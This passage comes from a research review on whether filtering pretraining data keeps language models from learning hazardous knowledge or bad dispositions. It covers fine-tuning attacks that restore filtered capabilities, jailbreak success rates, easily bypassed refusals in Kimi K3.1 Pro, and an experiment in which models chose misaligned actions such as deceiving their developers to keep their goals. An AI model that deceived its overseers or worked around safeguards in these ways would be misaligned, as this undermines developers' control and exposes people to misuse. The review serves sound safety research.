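| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression tripled the fine-tuning needed at the smallest model size and increased it 20-fold at the largest. The exact growth rate is uncertain because each point comes from one pretraining run and the researchers changed the suppression strength at the largest size. Still, the suppressed model needed the most fine-tuning at every size.

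Adding suppression moderately increased the loss on biology questions. At the largest model size, this loss was 0.59 above the unfiltered baseline, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone. The loss on general questions rose by 0.16 instead of 0.03. At the three smaller sizes, where suppression was stronger, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.70 to 1.01, about twice as much as with filtering alone.

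Applying suppression during pretraining seems to matter. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents, it needed only about 5% more fine-tuning than the filtered model. The comparison is imperfect because the later treatment raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.47, while suppression during pretraining raised it by 11.1. But a high loss doesn't by itself ensure resistance to fine-tuning. RMU raised the loss by 4.05 in the largest model, and fine-tuning on 0.15 million tokens undid that.

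Delaying suppression until 60% of the way through pretraining made the 521-million-parameter model even harder to retrain. Retraining it took 16 times as much fine-tuning as retraining a model with filtering alone, up from 13.5 times without the delay. The delay also did more harm to the model's performance on biology. The researchers suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, so suppression disrupts features that both use. Limiting suppression to the medical words within each document did less harm to biology but gave less protection.

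Medicine is a convenient stand-in for hazardous topics when testing this method because the web contains so much medical text. The largest model went through about 1,260 suppression steps. To match that, a developer targeting a narrow weapons topic might have to repeat a small set of documents many times. Nobody has tested whether that would work, or whether it would suppress dangerous details missing from those documents.

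### How little fine-tuning it took

The 0.10 million tokens in the first column is the result most relevant to filtering. It amounts to two or three training steps, and 0.0005% as much text as the model read in pretraining. At the chip speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the computation would take about two seconds on one H100, compared with about 40 seconds for the suppressed model. Every method failed within the attack budget of 100 steps.

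Token filtering did only a little better, at 0.23 million tokens. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold in a somewhat larger model. A model may therefore still catch up quickly when trained directly on the missing subject, even if filtering greatly slowed its learning during pretraining.

However, the filtered models regained little medical knowledge in those few steps. For the three smaller sizes, Glarou and Jaggi also report each model's loss on medical questions when it matched the baseline on PubMed papers.

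| Model size | Document filtering: before fine-tuning | Document filtering: on matching the baseline | Suppression: before fine-tuning | Suppression: on matching the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.36 | +1.39 | +3.91 | +2.84 |
| 224 million | +1.26 | +1.32 | +4.27 | +2.71 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +1.54 | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered models were no better at medical questions than before. The loss on general questions also rose by about 0.1, so the switch to journal prose may have hidden a small gain. But the models showed no sign of having closed the gap in medical knowledge.

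The first fine-tuning steps most likely taught the filtered models mainly how medical papers are written. The unfiltered baseline had learned its medicine from educational web pages and had not been fine-tuned on PubMed, so it was not especially good at predicting papers either. At the largest size, its loss on PubMed was only 0.21 lower than the document-filtered model's. A model can close that gap by learning the style and common vocabulary of the papers, without learning which drug treats which disease. A stricter test would fine-tune the baseline on the same papers and use its new loss as the target.

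The researchers continued the attack on their two largest models, to 8 million and 16 million tokens. On medical questions, the measure closer to usable knowledge, the suppressed models still did worse at the end than the document-filtered ones, but no longer did worse than the token-filtered ones.

### Why EleutherAI's models recovered so much less

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many, and the models still scored below their baseline on hazardous biology. Other filtering experiments found intermediate or conflicting results.

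| Experiment | Size and missing subject | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1.03 billion, medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Matched baseline's loss on papers |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion, several subjects | 0.5 million per subject | about 0.0005% | Most of the gap in loss remained |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion, hazardous biology | 305 million | 0.06% | Exam scores still below baseline |
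| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion | up to 0.4% | Matched baseline's loss on proteins |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 254 million, biology | 92 million | 2.5% | Matched baseline's loss on articles |

The most obvious difference is in what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the loss on papers had recovered, while O'Brien and colleagues tracked accuracy on exam questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the loss on papers recovered before the loss on medical questions did, so the choice of measure probably explains part of the gap.

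It can't be the whole explanation, because the other three experiments in the table also measured loss. One difference is that their baselines had trained on the same kind of text as the test. Shilov and colleagues, for example, trained and tested on Wikipedia, so the filtered model had to match a baseline already trained on many biology articles in the same style. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in every model's training data to keep differences in format from affecting the result. Their larger models recovered little from 0.5 million tokens, five times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed.

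The breadth of the subject may also matter. Almost any medical paper helps a model predict other medical papers a little, because they share terms for patients, doses and trials. WMDP-Bio questions cover details in a few specialised areas, and a paper on one virus may not help with a question about another. But there is far more medicine to relearn, so relearning might well take longer when measured by a test of medical facts.

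The effect of model size is unclear. As Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models grew ninefold, the fine-tuning they needed fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more tokens overall, because they had a larger gap to close, even though they learned faster from each step. EleutherAI's models are larger than any of the others, so these trends give conflicting predictions for them.

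The *Deep Ignorance* baseline was also stronger, with four times as many training tokens per parameter as Glarou and Jaggi's and extra science in its data. A stronger baseline gives the filtered model more to regain. *Deep Ignorance* also averages its result over four fine-tuning runs, two of which trained only small add-on sets of weights, whereas Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest learning rate for each model. An average can understate what the best single attack would achieve.

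No experiment has separated these explanations. Researchers could start inexpensively with EleutherAI's released models, fine-tuning the filtered model on the WMDP papers and recording its loss on held-out papers and its exam accuracy every few steps. If the loss matched the baseline's almost at once while accuracy lagged for thousands of steps, the choice of measure would account for much of the gap. If both recovered slowly, the more likely causes would be the subject, the size of the model or the strength of its baseline.

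## Why filtering toxic text gave different results

The filters described so far removed text about a subject to keep a model from learning about it. Other researchers have removed abusive or generally unsafe text to try to change how a model behaves, with less encouraging results. In 2025, two teams found that a model trained only on clean text could be harder to make safe than one trained on some of the bad text too. EleutherAI's explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for dispositions, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. Experiments from 2026 support only part of that explanation.

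### A trade-off known since 2023

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web pages filtered for toxicity with varying strictness. Heavy filtering produced models that wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text.

The strictest filter kept 61% of the data and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. The researchers note that having less training text may explain the drop, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the data raised the average by 1.7%. That reversed filter also gave the best results at identifying toxicity.

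### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so how well they can correct its behaviour afterwards matters more than how it behaves at that point. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind WMDP, tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* using Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained one version from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, and others on the same amount of clean text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, at levels of up to 25%. The version without 4chan stands in for a filtered model.

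The team gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and had an automatic rater score the toxicity of its output from 0 to 100. They also tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. Steering shifts some of the model's activations during generation along the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% 4chan data, with the clean model's figure first in each cell.

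| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
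| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on clean data was less toxic on both tests. After every treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic. The DPO result is the most convincing because the difference in toxicity is large and the two models' losses are nearly equal. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more than the clean model's. The losses are similar when the clean model is steered strongly and the 4chan model moderately, and the 4chan model is then still less toxic on Toxigen but not on the other test.

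The evidence on jailbreaks is weak. The team used an algorithm to search for prompts that would make the models produce harmful output. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors. Without steering, 80% succeeded against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model.

General ability hardly changed. With the number of training tokens held equal, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives other evidence that models can tolerate poor text. Large enough models, trained for long enough, predicted text better after training on raw web pages than on any of five versions filtered for quality. But more bad text is not always better, since toxicity under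 steering in the 4chan experiment was lowest at 10% and rose again beyond that.

### Why reading abuse might help

Li and colleagues explain their result by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in, so their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*|

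Each v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same direction). If a model was trained on little abusive text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with the direction for something useful, and steering away from toxicity then damages the useful feature too. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

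The evidence is less direct for the Olmo models. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. This suggests that this model represents toxicity more clearly, but it does not measure how much that representation overlaps with other concepts.

### Removing unsafe pages or rewriting them

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues removed unsafe text from a mostly educational corpus and tried several replacements. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the pages and another on only those that scored 0. They also trained models of the same size with rewritten versions of the unsafe pages added, which kept the information but explained the dangers.

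The team then instruction-tuned each model on data that included refusals. In the main comparison, the models then complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Next, the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to make models refuse less often, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average on nine general benchmarks |
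|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals based on the worst pages (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | not given |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% | 42.9% |

A final version reached about 8%. Unsafe passages in its pretraining data carried a special tag, and during generation a search procedure discarded continuations likely to lead to that tag.

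Filtering alone therefore did five points worse than no filtering. If each figure comes from a single training run, chance could account for some of that gap. The researchers warn that training only on safe text could leave a model with less factual knowledge, but their benchmark averages show almost no difference.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them, and that safety "is not about censorship". Their results support a narrower claim, because the model trained with rewritten pages had not read the harmful originals either. Reading about the same subjects in a safer form was enough for it to outperform the unfiltered model. The refusals and moral texts teach the wanted behaviour directly, so the gains from them are little evidence of whether exposure to harmful text is necessary. Rathi and Radford also found that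 refusal of medical questions was easier to teach after token removal, which is evidence against a general need for exposure.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when the rewritten pages and refusals entered training. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe before instruction tuning. With ordinary text generation, the safest models began on safe text and received the rewritten pages and refusals after 20% or 60% of training. This shows that rewriting and refusals improve on safe text alone. It doesn't show that filtering is worse than not filtering, because none of the four schedules used the unfiltered corpus.

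### EleutherAI's tests of the same models

These results seemed to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering lowered scores on hazardous biology and kept them below the baseline's after long fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues therefore attacked two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the model tried to help and how useful its answer was.

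In one attack, the team fine-tuned the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. In another attack, they put examples of compliance in the prompt, and the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking protected the models well. The two models had similar general ability. The team cautions that results from such small models may not carry over to large ones.

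The team therefore amended the earlier account. It proposes that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it when the behaviour requires no precise knowledge, as with toxicity or a willingness to comply. Scientific facts, by contrast, are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them.

The way the attacks work makes this plausible. A few examples can show a model what a compliant answer looks like, and it can then produce more using abilities it already has. But they can't teach it virology unless they happen to contain the fact it needs.

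But the two projects differ in much more than the type of text removed. The *Deep Ignorance* models were four times as large and had no instruction tuning, and *Deep Ignorance* tested their knowledge rather than their dispositions. If the hypothesis is right, filtering text to prevent a disposition should still give little protection when the model and training procedure match those of *Deep Ignorance*.

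### Dispositions that filtering did change

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), a team that included O'Brien, came close to that test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They used the same architecture and model size as *Deep Ignorance* and built their baseline from its unfiltered model. For the filtered model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeated text from the rest of the corpus.

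They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

| Model | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |

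Filtering clearly changed a disposition, which contradicts any claim that it can't. The score moved away from the 50% that guessing would give, so the change isn't simply confusion caused by missing knowledge of AI, which would push the score towards 50%. General ability barely fell, from an average of 49% to 48% after post-training. Still, adding about 1% of synthetic text about good behaviour worked much better than removing 9% of the corpus.

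A later result from the experiment in the table's last row also fits the 4chan experiment. After identical instruction and preference training, the model whose earlier training data included extra stories about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct. However, they trained only one model of each kind and tested them with two-option questions, which differ greatly from the real decisions an AI agent makes.

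Filtering also worked in a small study of social bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that removing the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic from a small corpus significantly reduced the model's bias, while removing as many harmless sentences did not. Rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias only a little, the opposite of what *Safety Pretraining* would suggest. But *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that rewriting a corpus substantially reduced toxic output, so the value of rewriting seems to depend on the method and on what researchers measure.

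The hypothesis is therefore too strong if it means that filtering cannot affect dispositions. Pretraining on clean text also made models less toxic in the 2023 and 4chan experiments, as long as nobody trained or steered them afterwards. The evidence better supports the claim that this effect is easy to override, and that a model pretrained on examples of the bad behaviour can be easier to correct.

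### Learning a missing skill from harmless examples

The other half of the hypothesis, that filtering works for knowledge, would be in doubt if a model could learn the filtered ability from text that a perfect filter would keep. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this with chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, meaning under attack. The rules require a player in check to get out of it, but the training games contained no examples of this.

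The first time a king was in check in held-out games, the filtered models ranked the legal replies almost as well as models trained on ordinary games. They ranked the human's move first among those replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for the models trained on ordinary games. They were worse at recognising which moves were legal. The researchers tested this with pairs of boards and two moves, where one move was legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. The largest filtered model preferred the legal move on both boards in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models.

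In a second version, the models could read replies to check but were never trained to predict them. One such model learned which replies were good, but not that it had to make one. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Much of the skill came from related positions. When the researchers also withheld training on positions where a careless move would expose the king, the estimated contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%. Withholding random positions reduced it by 19% or 33%. They describe the effect of filtering with a formula:

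change in log odds of a legal reply = ln((*f* + τ) / (1 + τ))

Here *f* is the share of the skill's own examples that remain, and τ is the contribution of all other data relative to those examples. With no examples left (*f* = 0), the odds of a legal reply at a given position are τ / (1 + τ) times those of a fully trained model. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.014, so this ratio fell from roughly 1/8 to 1/70. The gap also widened as models improved in the medical experiments.

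Yet better models also needed less data to close the gap. When the researchers restored the missing training, the models needed less than 1% of the tokens a new model would need, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps used to restart training. An equally difficult but arbitrary rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens, so the models were not just quick to learn rules in general.

A test on models with seven billion parameters gave a similar result for Rust, a programming language. After a filter cut Rust documents to 3% of their usual share, 18% of the model's answers to Rust tasks compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of the model's original training, raised the share that compiled to 37%, compared with 41% for an unfiltered model trained for as long.

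The effect of filtering may depend less on whether the target is knowledge or a disposition than on how much of it a model can learn from the remaining text. A model can partly infer the rules of chess and programming from related examples, and it can learn much of how to answer a check from ordinary chess games. Ordinary conversation also contains many examples of compliance. But few documents report a given laboratory result, so a particular mutation in a virus is harder to infer if the papers reporting it are missing.

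This reading also fits the conclusion of Casper and colleagues that filtering out a narrow topic protects less durably than filtering out a whole field. The original hypothesis would suggest the opposite, since the facts in a narrow topic should come from especially few documents. If a model can use the surrounding science to fill the gaps that filtering leaves, filtering would protect least well against skills that draw on general science, such as planning an experiment or finding out why it failed. The chess result makes that a reasonable worry, but nobody has tested it on hazardous biology.

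## Evidence from frontier developers

The chess and Rust results suggest that a capable model can learn much of a filtered skill from ordinary training. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a relevant comparison at a far larger scale. The company removed security-related material from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, before releasing its weights. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

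Anthropic and OpenAI have also filtered training data for large models, but their public statements about those models don't include a baseline of this kind, so the statements are much weaker evidence of what filtering does.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3. Most of the additional training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. As the amount of this training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security text in the mid-training (annealing) data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general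 coding tasks.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) refers to data removed from the "training corpus", which could include the main pretraining data. Maier's account is more specific and fits better with a model built on K3. Both versions were therefore probably trained on whatever security text was in K3's main pretraining data.

If so, Moonshot tested late filtering, which is probably weaker than filtering from the start. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. But late filtering makes a comparison practical at this size, because the two versions can share pretraining and only the later stages have to run twice.

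### A gap of about two tasks

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences against exploitation switched on. The model works as an agent and receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It solves a task if, within three attempts, it makes the program run code of its choosing.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for K3 and for an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Each of the four scores matches a whole number of tasks out of 21.

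| Model | Reported score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because on a test with several hundred tasks, only about one score in 45 would round to a multiple of one twenty-first. The test therefore probably has 21 tasks, or a small multiple such as 42.

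With the security data removed, the model solved two fewer of the 21 tasks. If the two versions' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller. But suppose the unfiltered version solved every task the released one did, plus two more. If the versions were equally capable, each of those two tasks would be as likely to favour one version as the other, and both would favour the unfiltered one a quarter of the time. With 42 tasks and a gap of four, the same calculation gives one time in 16.

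Maier concludes that removing the data had "a measurable but limited effect". That is too confident if the test is this small, because the result is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect two or three times larger than the one measured. Randomness in the reinforcement learning adds uncertainty, since two runs on identical data would produce different models.

The improvement over K3 is much clearer. The released model solved 10 more tasks than K3, and the unfiltered version solved 12 more, so about five-sixths of the gain remained after Moonshot filtered the security material. General coding practice may teach a model most of what it needs to write exploits, as ordinary chess games taught much of how to answer a check, or the filter may have missed a lot of security material. Both may be true, and Moonshot's scores can't distinguish between them.

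The test also gives the model much of the information it needs, including the source code and a hint. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones when the relevant text was in the prompt. A test in which the model had to find the vulnerability in a large program without help might show a larger effect from filtering.

Even if the gap is real, it may matter little to a persistent attacker. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the two scores would correspond to success rates of 54% and 43% per attempt. With six attempts instead of three, the two versions would solve 99% and 96% of tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some would probably stay unsolved after any number of attempts, but a safeguard that only makes success less frequent is weak against someone who can easily keep trying.

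### Coding scores and outside tests

Moonshot kept the general coding tasks to preserve ordinary programming skill. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's internal test of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3. It also scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

These scores rule out a collapse in coding ability, but K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning than K3, which could easily hide a loss of a few points from the removal. To measure any such loss, Moonshot would have to report coding scores for the unfiltered version too. The comparison with rivals is also rough because, as Maier notes, Moonshot took their scores from a mixture of leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs.

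Of the skills a filter should preserve, defensive security work is the closest to the exploit writing it is meant to remove, and it would need its own test. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. But defenders and attackers start with much the same task, finding a flaw, so a filter that made the model worse at writing exploits could also make it worse at these inspections. Attackers must then turn the flaw into a working exploit, while defenders only need to fix it. A filter might therefore target exploit writing, and separate scores for defensive work and exploit writing would show whether it had succeeded.

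TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Outside researchers Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) have since found, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, that the model's refusals are easy to get around. The effect of filtering the pretraining data therefore matters more, because a user who has bypassed the refusals is limited only by what the model can do.

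Government evaluators from the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. In one exercise, the evaluators asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

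No comparable test of K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared by early December. Rerunning the July tests would show how much the released model has narrowed the gap with closed models and whether it still trails them, as Moonshot maintains. Evaluators could measure the filter's effect only if they also had the unfiltered version. Publishing that version's weights would defeat the filter's purpose, but Moonshot could let an outside evaluator test both versions privately.

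Until someone does so, the 9.5-point gap rests on Moonshot's word and a test nobody else can inspect. Comparing two versions on the same private test is more trustworthy than comparing Moonshot's model with a rival's, because a flaw in the test should affect both versions similarly. Moonshot also had little reason to invent such a modest effect. The figures are reasonable evidence that the released model is still very good at writing exploits, but poor evidence of how much the removal helped.

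Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. It aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it judges K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company could meet this standard without any filtering if closed models were far enough ahead.

### Anthropic's account of chemistry and biology

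In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, gave a more negative account of filtering. He wrote that the company had looked into it for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. He acknowledged that its main attraction is that it would still work after a jailbreak or theft of the weights.

Wei reported that removing only text directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research could have improved those results, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data as well" but had not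 gained enough assurance. It is unclear whether he meant training examples of tool use or the documents that tools retrieve.

Anthropic observed the small effect of narrow filtering, but the need to remove a very broad range of science is Wei's estimate of what further work would have found.

O'Brien replied that such accounts from frontier companies are useful, but that he would want more evidence before changing his view of filtering. He asked how much dangerous capability each filter had removed, and how much related knowledge was lost with it, compared with an unfiltered baseline. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless science. His other questions were whether the tests were multiple-choice exams or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments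 at all or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

The answers could change what "relatively small" means. In the experiment Anthropic published in August 2025, filtering removed a third of the above-chance score on WMDP, but that was only 2.9 percentage points, so someone could fairly call the effect large or small. Wei may have had later experiments in mind, with stronger models and harder tests.

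Wei's account also conflicts less with *Deep Ignorance* than it first appears to. EleutherAI's blocklist removed a lot of ordinary news and medical text, so it was probably closer to Wei's broader filtering than to his narrow kind. The best evidence against him is EleutherAI's extra weak filter, which removed far less text but still had about 60% of the strong filter's effect. But EleutherAI measured this effect in a 6.9-billion-parameter model answering short questions. A much more capable model may work out more of the missing information, and practical tasks give it more opportunity to do so.

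O'Brien also questioned whether the loss to science has to be so large. Like Rathi and Radford, he suggested training a second version of the model on the removed text for trusted users, here registered biologists. This would address Wei's concern about science but not his concern about tools.

Another participant in the discussion extended the concern about tools, arguing that even a model with no dangerous knowledge in its weights could find the information with a search tool and reason about it. The developer would need another method to prevent this, such as monitoring, and if that method worked, filtering would be unnecessary.

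This conclusion follows only if monitoring almost never fails. If monitoring missed one dangerous conversation in 100, and filtering made half of those useless to the attacker, only one dangerous conversation in 200 would help the attacker. Filtering would also offer some protection if someone stole the weights, since a thief can run the model without monitoring.

Anthropic prefers its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, to filtering pretraining data. Wei argued that they give strong protection and are easy to update against new attacks. Only a company that keeps its weights private can rely on them, because users can run an open-weight model without the classifiers. Wei's argument therefore justifies Anthropic's choice much better than it would justify an open-weight developer giving up on filtering. In a footnote, Wei also leaves open the possibility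 of filtering other subjects with little legitimate use, or papers on how developers control AI systems.

### Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss

Another participant in the same discussion said that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reportedly to keep the model below the CBRN capability level at which Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic could not establish that the model was below that level, and it released it with the stricter safeguards.

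This account is second-hand. If it is accurate, it shows that filtering was not enough for Anthropic's purpose, but not that the filter had little effect. Suppose the threshold were 40 on some scale of dangerous capability, and the unfiltered model would have scored 60. A filter that lowered the score to 45 would have removed a quarter of the capability and still missed its target. Without a score for the unfiltered model, nobody can distinguish this case from one in which the filter achieved nothing.

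Evidence from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, is even more limited. Its model card briefly mentions a biosecurity filter but reports no measurement of the filter's effect.

### What removing text costs at high compute

Frontier developers also have to consider how filtering affects a model's general ability when they train on nearly all the text they can get. The closest evidence comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which Mohri and colleagues studied filters for quality rather than hazard. Quality filters helped when compute was limited, but large enough models trained for long enough did better with raw web pages than with filtered ones.

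Repetition is a likely reason. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text, and a quality filter keeps the best 2 trillion. With enough compute to train on only 1 trillion tokens, the developer should choose from the filtered text, since most of the raw text would go unused anyway. With enough compute for 20 trillion, training would take ten passes over the filtered text but only two over the raw text. The model learns less from each additional pass over the filtered text, while the discarded low-quality pages still contain something new.

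A hazard filter removes far less. If it took out 8% of the same corpus, 9.2 trillion tokens would remain, and the model would train on each page about 2.2 times instead of twice. This extra repetition should have very little effect on general ability, so the result for quality filters is not a reason to expect hazard filtering to noticeably weaken a large model overall.

However, a quality filter removes poor pages on every subject and usually leaves good pages on the same subjects, while a hazard filter removes most of what the corpus contains on a few subjects. Repeating the remaining pages during training doesn't bring that knowledge back. The harm to the model is concentrated in neighbouring fields such as virology, so an average over all web text would hardly show it.

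If large models can learn something useful from pages that a quality filter rejects, then harmless pages that a hazard filter removes by mistake may be more useful to a large model than to a small one. A developer already using all the available text can't replace those pages. The same ability may also help a large model learn from poor-quality hazardous text, such as a confused forum post that a filter trained on scientific papers fails to recognise.

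Mistakes also matter more in a hazard filter than in a quality filter. A few thousand low-quality pages make a model very slightly worse, but a few thousand pages on the hazardous topic may teach it much of what the developer wanted to keep from it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, imperfect filters did not become less effective as models grew, but those models were trained on little text for their size. Mohri and colleagues' result concerns models trained for much longer relative to the available text. To find out whether missed hazardous text matters more under those conditions, researchers would have to combine the two designs and train filtered and unfiltered models well beyond a single pass through the data.
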